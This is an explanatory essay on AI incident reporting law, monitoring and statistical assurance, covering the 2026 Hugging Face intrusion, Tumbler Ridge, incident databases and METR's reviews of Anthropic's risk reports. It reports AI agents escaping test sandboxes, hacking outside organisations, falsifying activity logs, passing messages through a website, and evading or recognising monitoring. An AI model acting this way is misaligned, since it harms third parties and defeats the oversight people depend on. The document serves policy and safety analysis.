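Article 55, which already applies, covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, while Article 73 does not. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that have signed it. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

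*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required reports of serious AI incidents. California followed in September with SB 53, which covers "frontier" developers, those that train the most powerful models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
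|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours |

The American deadlines are short, but few events trigger them. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or altering it. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer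 and Presta, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its environment has clearly met it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A few days later, OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role and said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

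OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but it did not have to notify California. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody had died, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. The law's deception trigger is less clear-cut, because outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and the test was of hacking, not deception. But for that trigger to apply, the state would also have had to find that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

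Whether EU law required OpenAI's report is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta, who draw on that article, are less sure that even this incident was reportable. They point out that it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or, arguably, seriously damage property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. If an agent breaks into a company and only reads some files, the incident might therefore not be reportable, even if the agent's behaviour is alarming.

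Another gap concerns unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this means the Act does not cover testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees, and warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they only use it in-house. The Hugging Face case is easier than some because OpenAI blamed a combination of models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not described as unreleased. If only a prototype had been involved, the exemption would have been a much stronger defence. That is odd, because a company knows least about its newest model and often tests it with some safeguards switched off.

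The AI Office is now testing how far its powers go. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

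### When the danger is a user

Incident rules cover harm that an AI system has already helped to cause, but they give companies little guidance on what to do when monitoring suggests that a user is about to hurt someone.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated checks flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to, because at the time it referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting.

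OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had relaxed this threshold and would have reported the account under the new one. It had also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The second account is a strong argument for warning the police. Banning a user protects the service but not the people that user may attack. The police can also combine a warning with information that a technology company lacks. In this case, officers had visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had at one point removed guns, which were later returned. Given that history, a report of violent conversations might have looked much more serious to them. Privacy law probably didn't prevent such a report, since Canada's federal privacy law for businesses allows disclosure without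 consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Some professions already accept a similar duty. Since the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff*, therapists in the state have had to take reasonable steps to protect people their patients seriously threaten.

A therapist, however, knows the patient, whereas a chatbot company has to find a few dangerous people among a vast number of strangers. Suppose one user in a million, out of a billion, is planning serious violence. An automated check that catches 80 per cent of these 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else would flag 800 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. Even if staff dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and none of the correct ones, about 1,000 of the 1,800 people reported would be harmless, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people describing intrusive thoughts.

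Those errors do harm. An unexpected visit from armed police can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI said that too many referrals could distress young people and their families. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. Others will switch to models that run on their own computers, where nobody monitors their conversations. In a country whose police pursue dissidents, routinely reporting users could do more harm than the violence it prevents.

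Hindsight also makes the Tumbler Ridge decision look easier than it was. The public knows that the owner of one account OpenAI banned later became a killer, but not how many owners of similar banned accounts hurt nobody. Without that number, no one can say how many false reports a lower threshold would have produced.

Still, the old threshold required an imminent risk, and conversations rarely reveal when someone plans to act. A person may describe a plan in detail without giving a date, so this requirement excludes many serious threats. A better test is whether the threat is credible, based on signs such as a named target, access to weapons and repeated planning. A trained person should decide whether to report the user, send the police only the relevant passages, and record the reasons even when no report is made. The company should also publish how many users it reports each year and,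 as far as the police will disclose it, how many of those reports proved justified. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

### Under-reporting and near misses

The incidents of 2026 suggest that official reports cover only some of what happens. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office about agents that targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers revealed the case in September. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, a reading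 that may well be correct given the Act's list of harms.

Other companies have also been slow to report incidents. In July KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had such incidents without disclosing them. By the end of November, both Google DeepMind and Meta had had such incidents. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

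Companies sometimes delay reporting because they want to finish investigating first. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month before writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report for situations like this.

Companies also have reasons not to report at all. A report can bring inspectors, lawsuits and bad press, while a rival that keeps quiet may face none of these. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reassure providers of general-purpose AI that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps with legal liability but does not prevent bad press.

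*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes a wider duty to report. The duty would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so a hospital that studies them can find problems with its alerts sooner than one that waits for a death.

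Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous situations to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. GovAI likewise suggests trying "safe harbours", which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Such exclusions matter because a company that knew of a danger and ignored it should not escape liability by reporting it.

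The main objection to a broad duty is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. An AI company's filters may block thousands of forbidden actions a day, and each could count as a near miss. A workable rule could require a report only when the company's own safeguards failed and something else prevented the harm, such as luck or the victim's defences. This rule would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim stopped, but not a refund that the travel company's software blocked as intended.

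Reports are also less useful if nobody independent checks them. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face incident, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July even though it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards and response had been. GovAI therefore recommends compulsory independent investigations of the most serious incidents, and rules on which data developers must preserve for them.

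### What incident databases can show

Public databases fill some of the gap that official reports leave. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news coverage. Their entries are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and they often describe how it happened. But a lack of entries is weak evidence that a system is safe, because journalists rarely hear about hard-to-notice failures, such as a loan model that wrongly rejects applicants.

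An incident database cannot show how common a failure is, because it records neither how many people use a system nor how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users causes 100 harmful incidents in a year, and 10 of them reach a database. The next year it has 20 million users and causes 80 incidents, but 20 reach the database because journalists have become interested. The number of entries has doubled, although the risk per user has fallen by 60 per cent. Comparisons between companies are unreliable for the same reason, and they tend to make the most open company look worse than it is.

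Comparing two lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. If companies report 15 incidents, journalists find 20, and 5 appear on both lists, then journalists have found a third of the incidents that companies reported. If they also find about a third of all incidents, the total is about 20 × 3, or 60, and half of those appear on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the two lists are independent, and they seldom are. Companies and journalists are both more likely to record a spectacular incident than a dull one, which makes the estimate too low.

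Operators can use an incident database without knowing any of these totals. A bank, for example, can read the entries about credit models and check whether its own monitoring would have caught each fault, and how soon. If it would have missed one, the bank can add a test for it.

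## How much assurance monitoring can give

A system may have a clean record because it is safe, or because its failures are rare or go unnoticed. Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, backed by evidence that others can examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term from accounting. In the paper's usage, an audit examines a system's results, mostly after launch, whereas assurance also examines how people design, build and run the system, and continues throughout its life.

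### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a claim about a system, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. Safety engineers have used assurance cases for decades. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Pan and colleagues recommend writing one for an AI system before giving it more autonomy. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if failure is defined, the conditions of use are described, and the evidence applies to those conditions.

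The travel company could write a short case for its assistant, which can look up customers' bookings. The claim is that the assistant reveals one customer's personal data to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The argument has four steps, and monitoring tests all of them after release. (The figures are invented.)

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Reading that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
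| The assistant can open only the bookings of the customer who has logged in | In a test, software blocked all 500 attempts to open other people's bookings | The log shows one lookup of somebody else's booking |
| Reviewers recognise a leak when they read one | They found 90 of 100 leaks that the company had planted in old conversations | They find fewer than 75 of the next 100 |
| Leaks are rare in real use | Reviewers read 4,000 random conversations and found no leak | They confirm one leak in the sample |
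| Future conversations will resemble the sample | The software and the mix of customers have stayed the same | The log shows a new model version, or travel agents with many clients start to use the assistant |

When a step is defeated, the company can no longer rely on the argument, although the claim may still be true. It then has to collect new evidence, narrow the claim or restrict the assistant. For instance, if travel agents start to use the assistant, the company could limit the claim to private customers and ask agents to phone until it has tested their accounts. If the company decides in advance which readings would defeat a step, those readings are harder to explain away later.

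Assurance cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

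### What a clean record proves

The third step in the table rests on a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* in each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, an operator can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 uses would still produce such a record 22 per cent of the time.

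A rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 20 leaks a month, because the travel company's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean conversations, which is all of the assistant's traffic for 15 months. Reading them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours.

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the bound further. If reviewers recognise only 90 per cent of leaks, 4,000 clean conversations count as 3,600, and the bound is 1 in 1,200. One confirmed leak among those 3,600 would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 760, which is enough to defeat the claim.

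A sample also gives less assurance when the uses in it are not independent. Suppose the 4,000 conversations come from 400 customers, and a fault affects either all of a customer's conversations or none of them. The company then has only 400 independent observations. Even with perfect reviewers, it could claim only that the fault affects fewer than 1 customer in 133.

### The evidence on driverless cars

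The same calculation gives very large numbers for driving, where deaths are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. By the same method, a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

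Developers can learn sooner from milder, more common events. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Exits from autonomous mode | Exits per 1,000 miles | Trend in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (may be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
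| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (may be chance) |

Waymo had the most exits but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate seemed to fall slightly, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under the simplest statistical model. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues found that the trend could easily have been chance. They concluded that they could not honestly report progress and should keep monitoring. They also warned against pooling exits with crashes. A car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over, so a low exit rate is only indirect evidence of safety.

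Waymo has since driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock required. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that its cars have covered 271 million miles with no driver. But that total combines many software versions and several cities. If the current version had driven 20 million of those miles without a death, that would show only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

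Injuries are common enough for a more useful comparison. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

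The main doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, and they drive on different roads, in different weather and often in older cars. Loupia cautions that the results depend on the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

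An outside study also found a large advantage for Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Over 50 million miles, Waymo would have had roughly 64 crashes at those rates and human drivers about 200.

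Waymo's average reduction in crashes may not hold in every city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Results for one city are less certain because they are based on fewer crashes. Over 2 million miles, for example, human drivers would have about eight crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, two or three. With so few crashes, a difference of just a few could hide a real advantage or suggest one that doesn't exist.

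Together, these studies provide strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they now operate. They do not establish how the death rates compare, and they provide no evidence about other companies' cars.

### Why updates and new settings weaken the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant. An update may change the rate, so strictly speaking, it resets *n* to zero.

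Frequent updates therefore limit what an operator can claim. The travel company's staff read 1,300 conversations a month. If the supplier changes the model every month, they read at most 1,300 conversations with each version. Since they recognise 90 per cent of leaks, even after ten years without finding one, the company can claim at most that the current version leaks in fewer than 1 in 390 conversations.

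An update seldom changes everything, so the old evidence keeps some of its value, and the company can concentrate on what the update might have broken. If it fears a fault that would leak data in 1 conversation in 200, about 670 clean conversations are enough to rule this out with 95 per cent confidence. If the update left the login system alone, the company may not need to repeat the permission test. But somebody should have to justify skipping the test, because companies can easily misjudge which changes are harmless, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Code to keep its replies short.

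A new setting raises a similar problem, because only uses in similar conditions count towards *n*. If a car has driven 100 million miles, with 2 per cent of them in heavy rain and none on ice, its developer has 2 million miles of evidence about heavy rain and no direct evidence about ice.

### When the first failure cannot be undone

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun. That is soon enough if the operator can reverse the harm, as with a wrong refund, or if early failures are small enough to serve as warnings. It is too late if an agent has deleted the only copy of a database or a thief has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

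A long clean record gives little assurance against such events. If an agent has completed *n* tasks without a disaster, and we considered every failure rate equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one disaster in the next *n* tasks is about 50 per cent. Few people would start with that assumption, but the calculation shows how much of their confidence must come from something other than the record.

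Much of the assurance from monitoring can come from testing safeguards separately. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command in 1 task in 1,000, a permission check misses 1 such attempt in 100, and the backups fail 1 time in 100. The operator would then lose data in 1 task in 10 million. The operator can check each of the three rates with a few hundred or a few thousand trials, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take 30 million tasks.

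This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and Pan and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. If the agent's password also lets it delete the backups, both safeguards may fail together. The rate of data loss could then be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

Monitoring can check that safeguards still work. For example, it can detect a failed backup or an unexplained change in permissions before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that can block an action, such as confining a model to an isolated environment. Only measures that can block an action can stop a first irreversible failure.

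### How much monitoring takes place

The available figures on monitoring measure different things, and none shows how many systems get regular checks. In the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. But a manufacturer may not follow its plan, and a hospital may monitor a tool that has none. Dolin and colleagues describe existing checks as often manual and sporadic, and based on average performance.

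Hospitals report more activity than one would expect from the 9 per cent figure. In January 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 65 per cent of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and one that tested a model only once, before launch, could have answered yes.

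*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) reports that continuous monitoring was absent in 90.6 per cent of 480 incidents. The paper took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. Software searched the incident reports for words that suggest monitoring and found them in 9.4 per cent of cases. The remaining 90.6 per cent are incidents whose reports showed no sign of monitoring, though some of the systems involved may have been monitored.

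News reports are a poor source for judging how many operators monitored their systems. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's dashboards. If half the operators had monitored their systems, but only one in five reports about those operators mentioned it, 10 per cent of the incidents would show evidence of monitoring.

The database also misses faults that monitoring catches early. Suppose 100 faults occur in monitored systems and 100 in unmonitored ones, and monitoring catches 90 before the public hears of them. The database then receives 10 incidents from monitored systems and 100 from unmonitored ones. Only 9 per cent of its entries come from monitored systems, although half of the faults occurred there and monitoring caught most of those.

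Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their sample covers only publicly visible failures and that missing documents may reflect poor reporting rather than poor practice. Yet they write that 90.6 per cent of incidents "lack monitoring systems", which their method cannot establish.

Their comparison of internal and external detection is also partly circular, because they used the way an incident was detected as one sign of whether monitoring existed. They classed 87.5 per cent of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring article, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other 456. "Compliant" is a loose term here, since the incidents date back to 2020 and the article could not have applied to anyone before August 2026.

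The study shows that outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, uncovered 95 per cent of these public incidents, and that the public can seldom tell whether an operator was monitoring. To find out how common monitoring is, researchers would have to randomly sample deployed systems, including those with no known incident, and ask each operator for its latest alert and how it responded.

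### Who checks the checker?

An operator that monitors its own system has an interest in finding no problems. Kim and colleagues therefore favour third-party assurance, though they accept that outsiders may lack access to critical information. Their method uses interviews with everyone involved, including users, and a rubric of good practice. They have tried it on only two systems, a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and discussed it with six experts.

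The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is in effect a long assurance case with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. The section also lists ways in which it could be wrong, such as the models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

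In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but they believed this mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

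They thus accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This matters for later models, because limited capabilities can justify confidence in one model but not in a more capable successor. To support the same claim about a successor, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards and its models' motives.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An evaluator can learn more by trying to evade a company's monitoring, as Rein and Kaufman did at OpenAI, than by reading the company's description of it.

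METR reached similarly mixed verdicts on another danger, that AI could speed up AI research to a catastrophic degree. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found its evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

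METR had access to extensive internal data for the November review, but readers cannot check much of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. This is an improvement on relying on Anthropic's judgement, but the public still has to trust METR's.

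Preparing for an outside review can itself expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them.

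Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is too few to estimate how many the search would miss. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. By the exact form of the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below 53 per cent. To support a miss rate below 5 per cent, Anthropic could plant about 60 realistic incidents among the transcripts, and the search would have to find every one. Because the answers are known in advance, such tests also measure how well a checker performs without relying on a second checker, which would itself need checking.

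### Does monitoring excuse premature release?

Critics of rapid release argue that a promise to monitor lets companies skip tests they should have done before release. A company can easily make that promise on the day of release, while the first users bear the risk, often without knowing it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes a race in which AI companies put immediate deployment ahead of careful evaluation. It warns that companies that neglect safety may win in the short term but harm society in the long term.

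Yet according to the same paper, many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. Demanding proof of safety in advance can also do harm. If a company with 100 cars had to drive 275 million miles before carrying its first passenger, it would wait more than 12 years. If its cars were as safe as Waymo's appear to be, people would meanwhile be injured in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

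There is also no agreed rule for deciding when a powerful general-purpose model is ready for release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) includes deployment decisions in its survey of unresolved problems. It also finds that emerging safety practices for these models often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

One way to judge a release is to ask whether a reasonable test could have found the fault beforehand. By that standard, the critics' charge is persuasive for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the company had no test for sycophancy. It is less persuasive for the "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI looked for before release but badly underestimated.

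When only real use can reveal a fault, the company can still decide how many people to expose to it at once. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so the next *m* uses could cause up to about 3*m*/*n* failures on average. If a company doubles its total use at each stage, *m* equals *n*, so it risks up to about three failures per stage on average, however long its clean record. Three wrong refunds may be acceptable if they reveal a fault, but three deaths are not, so a company whose product can kill has to expand in much smaller steps and rely mainly on safeguards that it tested before release.
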